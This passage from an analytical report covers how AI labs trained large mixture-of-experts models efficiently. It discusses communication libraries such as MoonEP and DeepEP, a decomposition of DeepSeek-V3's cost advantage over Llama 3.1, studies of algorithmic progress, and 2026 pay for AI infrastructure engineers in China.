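*MoonEP*, the library's public description, explains how the GPUs use the router's choices to plan temporary copies of the busiest experts on other GPUs before each layer's expert calculations. In the backward pass, the copies send their gradients to the original expert. If each GPU starts with 4,096 tokens and every token goes to 8 experts, each GPU receives exactly 32,768 pieces of work, however uneven the router's choices are. MarkTechPost's *Moonshot AI Open-Sources MoonEP* adds that these fixed sizes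 prevent the memory fragmentation that can make DeepSeek's library run out of memory.

Moonshot reported that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* counts MoonEP among the key reasons. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* says Moonshot credited the new attention, another architectural change, a sparser choice of experts, and better training and data recipes. The second account fits better with Moonshot's definition of efficiency, which is model improvement for a given amount of computation. A communication library makes the same computation finish sooner without making the model learn more from it. MoonEP helped by making such a sparse model practical to train.

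Moonshot's publication was also incomplete. *Complex KDA* (2026) notes that FlashKDA contains only kernels for running a finished model, not for training one. Outsiders could still train models with slower public kernels. By October, researchers had given FlashKDA to AI agents as a baseline to beat (*Evolving Agent Teams*, 2026).

### Avoiding the network problem

Two smaller developers needed even less of DeepSeek's engineering because they kept all of a layer's experts on one machine. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large with Prime Intellect, a company that manages GPU clusters. The model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of V3's total. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained K2-Horizon, which is unrelated to Kimi K2. Its largest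 version has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly two-thirds of V3's total.

Both teams used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a standard PyTorch feature. Each GPU permanently stores only a small share of every layer. Shortly before a layer runs, the GPUs collect its parameters from one another, then discard the borrowed parts afterwards. This also creates network traffic, but its amount and timing don't depend on how tokens are routed, so PyTorch can automatically overlap it with computation. Tokens travel to their experts over NVLink and never cross the slower network.

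The university's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), explains that its software has no pipeline because, in tests for an earlier model, the idle time had outweighed the memory savings. The run used BF16 arithmetic on H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. According to the report, the finished model came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open models released around the same time.

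Better hardware explains part of this simplicity. H200s have more memory than H800s and full NVLink bandwidth, and Arcee's B300s are two generations newer. American export rules kept such chips from DeepSeek, so a covert project with restricted hardware could not simply copy these layouts.

Arcee also changed its model to suit the hardware. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues write that they routed each token to four large experts, instead of the eight small ones in their earlier models, because this raised throughput. The report lists 23 authors by name, seven of them from Prime Intellect, and a separate company supplied the data.

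### Meituan's hand-written kernels

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, took nearly the opposite approach with LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan counts as a lean lab only because it is new to the field. It trained the model on tens of thousands of accelerators within 30 days.

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team changed the model to hide the delay from expert traffic. The team adopted a published design with a shortcut around the experts, which lets ordinary calculations continue while tokens are travelling. The share of time GPUs spent waiting for expert traffic fell from 25.3% to 8.4%. For the pipeline, the team used V-ZB, a later schedule by the Sea AI Lab researchers, which balances memory between stages. It also avoided relying mainly on all-to-all exchanges because they were unstable on its network.

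Meituan's engineers rewrote many kernels themselves, partly because the company wanted every repeated step to give identical results. Their deterministic kernel for attention gradients ran 95% as fast as the ordinary version. They sped up matrix multiplication in the experts by between 5% and 45%. For the serving system, they wrote communication kernels with PTX instructions that outperformed Nvidia's standard library at message sizes from 4 kilobytes to 96 megabytes. Evidently, engineers outside DeepSeek could do such work too.

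| Model | Borrowed from public work | Written or changed by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | TorchTitan training framework, Liger and Cut Cross-Entropy kernels, a distributed version of Muon | Changes to TorchTitan and Muon, expert balancing, data loading |
| K2-Horizon | PyTorch's FSDP, FlashAttention | xLLM training framework, job control, loss monitor |
| LongCat-Flash | V-ZB schedule, shortcut design; DeepSeek's DeepEP for serving | Deterministic kernels, expert multiplication, communication kernels, fault recovery |

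A team with a few good systems programmers and recent chips can train a large mixture-of-experts model mostly with public tools, but a team working at Meituan's scale will probably write much of its own code. Neither K2 nor any of these three models used DualPipe.

### Where DeepSeek's code went

DeepSeek released four relevant pieces of code in February 2025: DualPipe, the matrix library DeepGEMM, the communication library DeepEP, and FlashMLA, a set of kernels for the compressed attention that DeepSeek's models use. FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP became part of the serving program SGLang, and LMSYS used updated versions of them when it prepared SGLang for DeepSeek-V4.

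Most borrowers had to adapt what they took. FlashMLA accepts only certain numbers of attention heads, so the SGLang developers filled in the missing heads with dummy data instead of rewriting the kernel. Meituan modified DeepEP because some of LongCat's experts do no calculation and need no communication. Meituan also replaced DeepGEMM's arrangement of small multiplications, which rounds the number of tokens up to a multiple of 64 and wastes work when an expert has only a few. Its replacement rounds to a multiple of eight.

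DeepEP was reused most widely, including on other companies' chips. The Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads adapted it in *MT DeepEP*, whose citation entry names nine authors for the original library. *A Fast, Programmable GPU-to-CPU Invocation Layer for GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) compares an AMD version with three rivals. The newest rival had up to 2.3 times lower latency than the best competitor. It was the fastest on eight machines at every number of tokens tested, but on two or four machines it led only when there were few tokens, because it sends a separate copy to every GPU. Another library sends a single copy to each machine and forwards it within the machine, as DeepSeek had described for V3.

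New hardware keeps creating a need to rework communication code. In *UBEP*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) redesigned the communication library for "superpods", systems such as Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 that join many chips by very fast links. *UBEP* lists 19 authors, about twice as many as DeepEP.

### The TorchTitan test

Engineers at PyTorch and Nebius, a cloud company, made the clearest measurement of how much DeepSeek's code helps others. They briefly trained V3's full 671-billion-parameter architecture on 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 32 machines. They used TorchTitan, PyTorch's public framework for large training runs, and spread each layer's experts over 32 GPUs.

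| Configuration | Tokens per second | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, standard all-to-all | 651 | – |
| BF16, DeepEP | 859 | 32% |
| MXFP8 in the experts, DeepEP | 918 | 41% |

DeepEP accounted for almost four-fifths of the total gain, and MXFP8 added about 7% on top of DeepEP. The team did not test MXFP8 without DeepEP on this model, so its separate effect is unknown. MXFP8 might help more in future, because a gap in PyTorch's compiler prevented the team from using it outside the routed experts. In a test on a smaller, 16-billion-parameter model, loss was practically the same in MXFP8 and BF16, but the test ran for only 1,500 steps.

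Specialists at PyTorch, Nebius and Nvidia, whose staff the team thanks for their contributions, connected DeepEP to TorchTitan. A lab with a suitable cluster can now download the scripts and get the 32% gain without employing anyone who could have written DeepEP.

But it does not match DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours imply that V3's pre-training averaged about 1,540 tokens per second on each H800. The TorchTitan figures must also be per GPU, since they would be far too low for a whole cluster. The best TorchTitan configuration reached 60% of DeepSeek's rate on chips with more than twice the rated speed. It used about 9% of its chips' BF16 peak, compared with 34% for DeepSeek.

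The comparison is too harsh on TorchTitan. Its run used texts twice as long, which increases the computation needed for attention, and repeated the entire forward pass to save memory, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. PyTorch and Nebius were also comparing settings, not trying to match DeepSeek. But these differences explain only part of the almost fourfold gap. The rest comes from the layout, the schedule and the tuning that a library does not provide.

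### Work that remains after the download

Engineers still have to fit the software to the cluster. Arcee found that early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support its new B300s, while later ones ran more slowly. Its engineers tested the versions in between, halving the range each time, until they found one that worked well. A later upgrade made training about 5% faster. This work takes patience and good measurements but doesn't require writing a kernel.

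A new model can require much of the borrowed code to be reworked. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that K3's architecture broke most of the assumptions in existing serving software, and that the software's developers needed help from Moonshot and Nvidia to support the model at launch. Applied Compute, which offers customers further training of K3, had to redesign parts of its own system to do this efficiently. Switching chip makers is harder still. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes separate communication methods, fused kernels and accuracy checks for Huawei's processors.

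Debugging is difficult because a faulty training run can look normal. Meituan compared different versions of the same operations and found that the loss could differ by less than 0.001 while benchmark scores differed by more than five percentage points. It had no easy way to predict such effects. When LMSYS prepared DeepSeek-V4 for reinforcement learning, it found that adding one set of gradients across GPUs in BF16 favoured the largest values, so it switched only that exchange to 32 bits. Finding such a fault requires knowledge of both the model and the hardware.

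Recovery from failures is easier to automate. LongCat's training had 20 faults, and Meituan's software handled each one in under ten minutes without human help. 98.48% of the running time contributed to the finished model. Nebius sells part of this capability with its clusters. Software continuously tests the GPUs and network links and replaces machines that fall below a threshold.

Some failures still need a person's judgement. K2-Horizon's team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times while pre-training its largest model. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. An automatic monitor restarted the run from step 199,500, but most attempts failed again at almost the same place. Returning to step 196,000 solved that problem, but another appeared a thousand steps later. The monitor restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before the run went back to an earlier one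 and got past the failure. The team sets no limit on these restarts because an engineer can infer from repeated failures that the checkpoint itself may be bad.

Even with downloaded kernels, a covert project would need people who can keep a large training run working for weeks. Many people with this skill work for cloud providers and cluster operators, and they would not appear on a list of kernel authors.

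## DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1: how much of the saving was systems engineering

Moonshot and several other labs trained strong models cheaply without DualPipe or 8-bit arithmetic, but that doesn't show how much the two techniques saved DeepSeek. V3's reputation for economy rests largely on a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the final training run of Meta's model at 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times the 2.788 million that V3 took. Tom's Hardware credited an advantage of about this size to PTX and other optimisations, and both companies have published enough figures to check that claim.

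### Splitting the gap into factors

The number of GPU-hours needed to train a model depends on the operations per token, the number of tokens, and the speed of each GPU. Zhao and colleagues count the operations per token for both models. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the token count for Llama. Dividing the total operations by the GPU-hours gives the average speed of each GPU.

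| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Total FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10.3 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |
| Average FLOP per second per GPU | 344 trillion | 369 trillion | 0.93 |

V3 took fewer GPU-hours to train than Llama nearly entirely because its training required fewer operations. If Meta's GPUs had run at V3's average speed, Llama would still have taken 28.8 million GPU-hours. Higher speed therefore accounts for about 2 million of the 28 million GPU-hours that separate the two models.

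Even this small advantage depends on how we count operations. If we count six per active parameter per token, which leaves out attention, Llama 3.1's training took 11.5 times as many operations as V3's, and V3's GPUs were about 4% slower than Meta's. The difference in chips has little effect on this comparison, because the H800's restrictions do not slow the arithmetic that training uses.

Interruptions probably explain part of the difference in average speed. While Llama was training on 16,384 GPUs, each one delivered about 400 trillion operations per second, well above the average of 344 trillion over all its reported GPU-hours. Meta logged 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs and 72 caused by GPU memory. Some of Llama's GPU-hours may also have gone to later stages of training. V3's reported hours show no similar loss. Zhao and colleagues measured 273 billion tokens a day on the cluster,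 at which rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, the same time implied by the reported pre-training hours. Either the run hardly ever stopped, or DeepSeek left the lost time out of its reported hours. DeepSeek's cluster was also an eighth the size of Meta's, so it had far fewer parts that could fail.

### Utilisation against two different peaks

V3's utilisation looks good or poor depending on which peak speed its achieved speed is compared with. DeepSeek uses the BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second per GPU, although most of V3's matrix multiplications ran in FP8, which has a peak of 1,979 trillion. Zhao and colleagues report an achieved speed of 385 trillion, or 432 trillion if they count attention in full. The lower figure is stricter because it counts only the half of the attention calculation that a language model needs to relate each token to earlier ones. Both figures are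 higher than the 340 trillion from the six-operations formula, which ignores attention.

| Run | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs | 430 | 43% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs | 400 | 41% | not used |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long texts | 380 | 38% | not used |
| DeepSeek-V3, half of attention counted | 385 | 39% | 19% |
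| DeepSeek-V3, all of attention counted | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The BF16 figure is the right one for comparing how much useful work each company got from a chip, and by that measure the companies are about equal. The FP8 figure shows how much of the available speed DeepSeek left unused, but it slightly overstates the amount because attention stayed in higher precision. If everything except attention ran in FP8, the highest possible speed was about 1,800 trillion operations per second, and V3 reached a little over a fifth of that.

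DeepSeek's chips therefore had almost twice the available speed of Meta's but delivered the same throughput. DeepSeek lost the extra speed to reserving multiprocessors for communication, waiting in the pipeline, converting numbers and multiplying the small matrices that experts produce. Meta had an easier job because its model was dense, meaning that it used all its parameters on every token and had no experts to send tokens to.

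Meta had strong systems engineers. They built their own version of Nvidia's communication library, changed the pipeline schedule so that it could handle any number of small batches, and wrote tools that predicted the memory use and speed of different layouts. Meta still used 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 required, which is strong evidence against the idea that such engineering is enough to make training cheap.

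### Why V3 needed so few operations

Meta decided against a mixture-of-experts model "to maximize training stability" and because it wanted a design that was simple to scale. DeepSeek accepted the extra complexity of mixture-of-experts and got a model that scored about the same. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, V3 scored 88.5 and Llama 88.6. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, V3 scored 75.9 and Llama 73.3.

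The mixture-of-experts design probably doesn't explain the whole tenfold reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from earlier studies that a mixture-of-experts model needs about half as much computation as a dense one for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests a factor of 3 for DeepSeek's more elaborate version. That leaves a factor of 3 to 5 for everything else.

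Part of the saving comes from the choice of Llama 3.1 405B as the comparison. It was an unusually large dense model, and few other models would have made V3's saving look as large. Zhao and colleagues also list Qwen-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which needs 394 billion operations per token. V3 needs only 37% fewer.

Data is another likely cause. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, and DeepSeek had five more months to improve on what Meta had published. DeepSeek also used outputs from R1, its specialised reasoning model, to teach V3 to reason during post-training. SemiAnalysis believes some of DeepSeek's training data also came from OpenAI's models. Training on other models' outputs can raise benchmark scores without adding much to the training cost.

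Josephson attributes V3's low cost to mixture-of-experts, mixed precision and multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing the key-value cache. Multi-head latent attention probably did little to reduce the training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* presents it as a way to make the finished model cheaper to run, and credits mixture-of-experts with making training cheaper. According to SemiAnalysis, multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache by about 93% and took a team several months to develop.

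### What V3 might have cost with ordinary communication

The calculation so far understates the engineers' contribution because it takes V3's speed as given. A sparse model normally runs much more slowly than a dense one, because its GPUs sit idle while tokens travel between machines. If nobody had solved that problem, the tenfold reduction in operations would have produced a much smaller reduction in GPU-hours.

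DeepSeek's ratio of computation to communication was about 1 to 1, so running the two without any overlap would have at most roughly doubled the training time, to 5.6 million GPU-hours.

The measured training step suggests a somewhat smaller slowdown, because only 13.95 of its 19.93 seconds overlapped computation with communication. If that communication had run separately and taken another 13.95 seconds, the step would have lasted about 34 seconds, or 1.7 times as long.

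The loss could also have been larger, because the 1-to-1 ratio presumably already reflects DeepSeek's efforts to reduce traffic. A simple kernel would send a separate copy of each token to each of its eight experts, up to twice the four copies that DeepSeek's system allows. Sending the tokens out in BF16 instead of FP8 would raise the traffic by another third.

| Scenario | Time relative to the actual run | GPU-hours | Llama's GPU-hours ÷ V3's |
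|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 2.8 million | 11.1 |
| No overlap, based on the measured step | 1.7 | 4.7 million | 6.5 |
| No overlap, based on the 1-to-1 ratio | 2 | 5.6 million | 5.5 |
| No overlap and twice the traffic | 3 | 8.4 million | 3.7 |
| The same, with tokens sent in BF16 | 3.7 | 10.2 million | 3.0 |

The last row is more plausible than it may look. The TorchTitan test of V3's architecture reached about a quarter of DeepSeek's utilisation, which would imply a bill similar to the one in that row, although the test was not an attempt to match DeepSeek. Kimi K2 is evidence against the row. Moonshot used an older public schedule to overlap its expert traffic with computation, so a competent team in DeepSeek's position would probably have managed some overlap too.

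Training V3 in BF16 instead of 8-bit arithmetic would also have added roughly half a million GPU-hours, if 8-bit arithmetic gave V3 the 15% to 21% speed gains that other teams have measured.

DeepSeek's systems work probably cut the training cost by a factor of about 2, and by 4 at most. Without it, V3 would still have been several times cheaper than Llama. But the resulting delay might have mattered more to DeepSeek than the extra cost, since it could not easily add GPUs. On the same 2,048 GPUs, doubling the cost would have meant three and a half months of pre-training instead of less than two, and the worst case in the table would have meant more than six. By then competitors would have released better models.

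How much of the saving to credit to the engineers also depends on which model one starts from. The kernels that move tokens between experts may have halved DeepSeek's bill, but they would have saved Meta nothing because Llama has no experts. V3's use of experts reduced the number of operations and created the opportunity for this engineering, which turned the reduction into fewer GPU-hours.

### Decisions that were both research and engineering

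DeepSeek's rule that a token may go to at most four machines shows how much the model's architecture and the systems engineering depended on each other. The rule appears in the chapter on architecture, but DeepSeek adopted it because of the network's speed, and it saves traffic only with the kernel that sends a single copy of a token to each machine.

The table shows how many copies of a token must be sent over the network under each combination. It treats all eight machines alike and assumes that an unrestricted router chooses at random.

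| | Router may use any machine | Router may use four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel sends a copy to every expert | 8 | 8 |
| Kernel sends a copy to every machine | about 5.3 on average | at most 4 |

The routing rule saves nothing when added to the simple kernel, but it saves at least a quarter of the remaining traffic when added to the better one. Because the rule's value depends on whether the better kernel is already in place, the total saving cannot be divided between the two.

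The researchers chose a routing rule that would reduce traffic, but Zhao and colleagues write that it made the engineers' kernels harder to program, since the kernels now had to coordinate two links with very different speeds. The kernels also restricted what the researchers could do with the router.

Meta made similar trade-offs in Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts. The first pipeline stage also has to handle the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the last has to turn numbers into predictions, so Meta removed one layer from each to even out the load. That left the model with 126 layers instead of the 128 that an even split over its 16 stages would have allowed. Someone who saw only the finished architecture might think Meta chose 126 because of research on how deep a model should be.

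Meta's choice of a dense model may be the most expensive example. The stability Meta wanted is partly a systems concern, because a lab that trusts its infrastructure to recover quickly from failures can take more risks with the architecture. DeepSeek's engineers had already trained V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, before they started on V3. That experience probably made it easier for its researchers to choose the design that saved most of the operations.

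### Estimates for the industry as a whole

Comparing only two models can be misleading, so studies of longer periods are useful. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, which is much the same as Amodei's compute multiplier.

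They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but adding all of them to an older type of network gave only 7.9. So the credit for pure research is also hard to divide.

Two changes stood out because their value grows with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, older networks that read text word by word, to transformers, which all the models discussed here use. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other was a 2022 correction to the rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total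 gain of about 3,360-fold.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. It also does little to explain why one lab trains more efficiently than another, because by 2024 Meta and DeepSeek both used transformers and knew the corrected rule. The total excludes systems work such as pipeline parallelism, because the study counts operations and pipeline parallelism does not change their number. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this omission and name FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, as another example. Josephson, by contrast, includes FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements that together gave a small test model a 3.5-fold gain, so the division between algorithms and engineering depends on the definition used.

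Their results suggest that small developers benefit less from research than large ones, since the biggest inventions pay off only with a lot of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this with two formulas, in which C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Economists usually assume

C = A × T

so that better algorithms help at any scale. In the extreme alternative,

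C = min(A, T) × T

better algorithms help only as long as T is larger than A. A lab with T = 10 gains nothing when A rises from 10 to 20, whereas a lab with T = 20 doubles its capability. But the same work offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers looked for algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. Labs with few chips might have found different ones.

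*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen are systems work by Barnett's categories. Seven of these make a training step more efficient, and nine spread training over many chips. Thirteen of the sixteen are faster than the methods they replace and give mathematically the same result.

| Type of innovation | Number | Examples |
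|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 8 | transformer, DeepSeek's experts |
| Training method | 6 | AdamW, prediction of several tokens at once |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | removal of duplicate lines |
| Scaling laws | 2 | the 2022 correction |
| Cheaper training steps | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit formats |
| Training across many chips | 9 | pipeline and tensor parallelism |

Systems work therefore makes up 44% of the list, but the count does not measure how much each technique saved, and one new architecture may save more than ten faster kernels. The list also omits most of the work DeepSeek's engineers are known for. Barnett traced techniques to the earlier papers that the developers cited, so the list includes Sea AI Lab's pipeline research but not DualPipe. All five listed innovations that came from DeepSeek itself concern the model or how it learns.

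Barnett's figures show that systems innovations can take much less computation to develop than new architectures. Someone who invents a faster way to get the same answer can test it in a few training steps, and eight of the sixteen systems innovations used a negligible number of operations. But the tests may need many GPUs at once. The experiments for one combination of parallelism methods used hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Developing DeepSeek's latent attention took around 1.6 × 10²³ operations, 4% of V3's total, because researchers can judge a new architecture only by training models with it.

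Byrnes offers a reason why systems work hardly shows up in long-run statistics. Chips get faster and clusters get larger, and each change lowers utilisation until engineers adapt the software. Suppose a company runs at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the network is too slow, and then returns to 60% by writing better code. An outsider would see only that the company has more chips, but an insider might call the recovery from 40% to 60% a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of fourfold algorithmic progress per year includes some of these gains, which are then counted again as growth in computing power.

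V3 fits this description well. The switch from dense to sparse would have lowered utilisation, but DeepSeek's engineers brought it back to about Llama's level. Comparing utilisation does not reveal this work, without which the bill might have been two to four times as high. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, guesses that on a fixed set-up such work gives about a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version and a 3-fold gain over one that people have already improved for some months. The 3-fold figure is in line with the estimate for V3. Byrnes argues more convincingly that the gains cannot continue indefinitely, because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation and no number can have less than one bit.

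The largest developers have begun to publish their own figures, but these do not show how much of the improvement came from systems engineering either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models over time, in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. The loss falls in both, but more chips, better use of the chips, and better algorithms or data can all lower it.

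### How labs with fewer chips keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses three ways a developer can compete with rivals that have ten times its computing power: inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs, often called distillation. Low-level engineering is not among the three, unless a better kernel counts as a new method.

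Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute invent faster. Scarcity may push them towards risky ideas that save computation, but testing ideas also takes computation, and the richest labs can hire the best people. Small labs can copy larger ones, but larger labs can copy them too, especially when the smaller lab publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does. Distillation is the most promising of the three because it favours the lab that is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason.

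If this is right, some of what looks like engineering talent at a lean lab is really access to a stronger model. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's outputs. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's analysis, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of this text. About 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Collecting such text doesn't require expertise in GPU kernels or in designing new architectures.

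Epoch AI's figures also provide the best argument that the V3–Llama comparison gives systems engineers too little credit. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and even MiniMax and its competitor Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training runs. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours exclude all such work. Code that doubles the speed of training also doubles the number of designs that researchers can test on the same chips, so good infrastructure may account for some of the reduction in operations. The effect is strongest for tests on dozens or hundreds of GPUs, which Josephson considers large enough to identify the inventions that help at scale, and weakest for experiments that fit on one machine, which need no traffic between machines.

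## The 2026 hiring market for AI infrastructure engineers in China

If faster code lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips, companies with expensive chips should pay well for people who can write it, and Chinese companies now do. Leiphone's *大模型「土木系」终翻身* (October 2026) quotes an executive at an AI start-up who puts the best pay packages for infrastructure engineers at 7 to 8 million yuan a year ($1.0 to $1.2 million), and those for algorithm staff, the Chinese industry's term for people who design and train models, at 5 to 14 million. Large companies used to pay infrastructure engineers less than 3 million, and people in the industry called their work the civil engineering of computing, meaning the dirtiest work for the lowest pay.

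Such figures are estimates by recruiters and insiders, and most come from a single person. Recruiters also profit when employers believe talent is scarce.

### Average pay and top pay

The two occupations look similar in the averages published by Maimai, a Chinese networking and job site. *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives Maimai's figures for scientists and algorithm researchers. *AI能力正成为职场硬通货* (2026), from the news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives the average for all new AI jobs. The infrastructure figures come from Leiphone. The internship is a single offer that a student in Tsinghua University's most selective computing programme posted online, as Huxiu reported in *实习生，月入12万* (2026).

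| Group | Monthly pay in yuan | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and team heads | 132,796 | January–April 2026 |
| One intern at DeepSeek, 22 days at 5,500 | 121,000 | July 2026 |
| Algorithm researchers | 74,441 | January–April 2026 |
| Infrastructure engineers | about 73,000 | October 2026 |
| All newly advertised AI jobs | 63,160 | January–July 2026 |
| Engineers who deploy existing serving software | 40,000–50,000 | October 2026 |

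The average infrastructure engineer therefore earns about as much as the average algorithm researcher. Top researchers earn much more than top infrastructure engineers, and the gap is probably wider than Leiphone's ranges suggest. The technology outlet 智能涌现 reports in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* that a few people on each company's model team get more than 100 million yuan a year, and another 10 to 20 at each large company get more than 10 million. Even beginning researchers can earn nearly as much as the best infrastructure engineers. A Tsinghua professor told Yang Zhijie (杨智杰), for *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (2026), that new PhDs from the university's large-model group can earn over 6 million yuan a year.

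Pay doesn't measure scarcity very well, as the rise in infrastructure pay illustrates. Research scientists are paid more than infrastructure engineers, but that doesn't mean they are scarcer.

### Why pay rose so fast

A recruiter told Leiphone about an infrastructure engineer in Shenzhen who earned 300,000 yuan in 2024, 500,000 in 2025 and 1 million after changing jobs in 2026. The skill was presumably just as hard to learn in 2024, so the engineer's pay rose because employers wanted the skill more.

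From 2022 to 2024, Chinese companies were trying to match ChatGPT, and they tolerated wasted computing power as long as the cluster stayed up. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, rivals began asking how so small a company had built it, and they decided that infrastructure was part of the answer. By February, a non-profit research institute was already offering higher pay for some infrastructure posts, according to Wenxuecity (2025). In *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* (The Straits Times, 2025), a headhunter said that demand for AI staff in general far exceeded the number of qualified people.

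A simple approximation shows how a surge in demand and a slow-to-learn skill can produce the same wage:

pay rise ≈ growth in demand / (s + d)

Here s and d are the percentages by which the number of engineers grows and employers cut their hiring when pay rises by 1%. Suppose demand grows by 30% and d is 0.5. In the first year hardly anyone has time to retrain, so s is perhaps 0.1 and pay rises by 50%. If newcomers can learn the job in two years, s might then reach 1.5, which would shrink the rise to 15%. If they need ten years, s stays near 0.1 and the rise stays near 50%. The first-year rise is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by looking at pay in later years.

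Infrastructure pay was still rising 21 months after R1, and Leiphone's recruiter expects it to keep rising for another two or three years. This is some evidence that newcomers learn slowly, but not strong evidence, because demand kept growing over the same period.

High chip prices also push up pay, regardless of how hard the skill is to learn. An expert in compute scheduling told Leiphone that average GPU utilisation in the industry is only 25% to 27%, and that a good team can reach 40%. Raising the utilisation of 1,000 GPUs from 26% to 40% is worth as much as buying 540 more. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs costs about 13 million yuan in China, so the extra GPUs would cost some 870 million yuan. Twenty engineers earning 8 million yuan each would cost 160 million a year. An employer with enough chips could pay such salaries even if the skill were fairly common, although competition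 among engineers would then bring pay down.

If the utilisation figures are shares of peak arithmetic speed, 40% is about what both DeepSeek and Meta achieved in training. But "utilisation" in a company's accounts often includes chips with no job assigned, and better scheduling can put those chips to use without anyone changing a kernel.

The best evidence of a real shortage is a ratio that Yang quotes from Maimai. For low-level computing talent, supply was 0.26 of demand in spring 2026, or nearly four openings for each high-performance-computing engineer. This ratio comes from one job site, so it depends on who is looking for work there. In the wider AI market, a large increase in openings did not raise average pay much. New AI postings on Maimai rose by 789% in the first seven months of 2026, while their average pay rose by only 2.74%, according to *月薪最高20万，脉脉上线AI人才节* (2026), from Ziniu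 News (紫牛新闻). A shift towards lower-paid jobs probably held the average down, since 61% of the new openings were in application development and only about 25% were in what Maimai calls the technical foundation.

Chinese employers have also changed their minds about which skill is scarce. A headhunter interviewed for Xu Xiaofei's (徐晓飞) *AI人才3次大迁徙* (2026) said that the earlier waves of poaching targeted people with pre-training experience. By mid-2026, Huxiu reported that the fiercest competition was for developers of AI agents. Infrastructure engineers became fashionable between those two waves, and their pay partly reflects a belief about why DeepSeek succeeded. The comparison with Llama suggests that this belief was only partly right.

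### Inference and kernels rather than training

The engineers whose pay has doubled mostly make finished models cheaper to run. Leiphone's interviewees single out inference optimisation (serving more users per chip) and quantisation (storing a model in fewer bits). Kernel developers are also in strong demand. People who build training frameworks have had raises too, but demand for them is modest because only the largest internet and cloud companies can afford a dedicated team. Some start-ups have abolished their training groups and kept only their inference and kernel teams.

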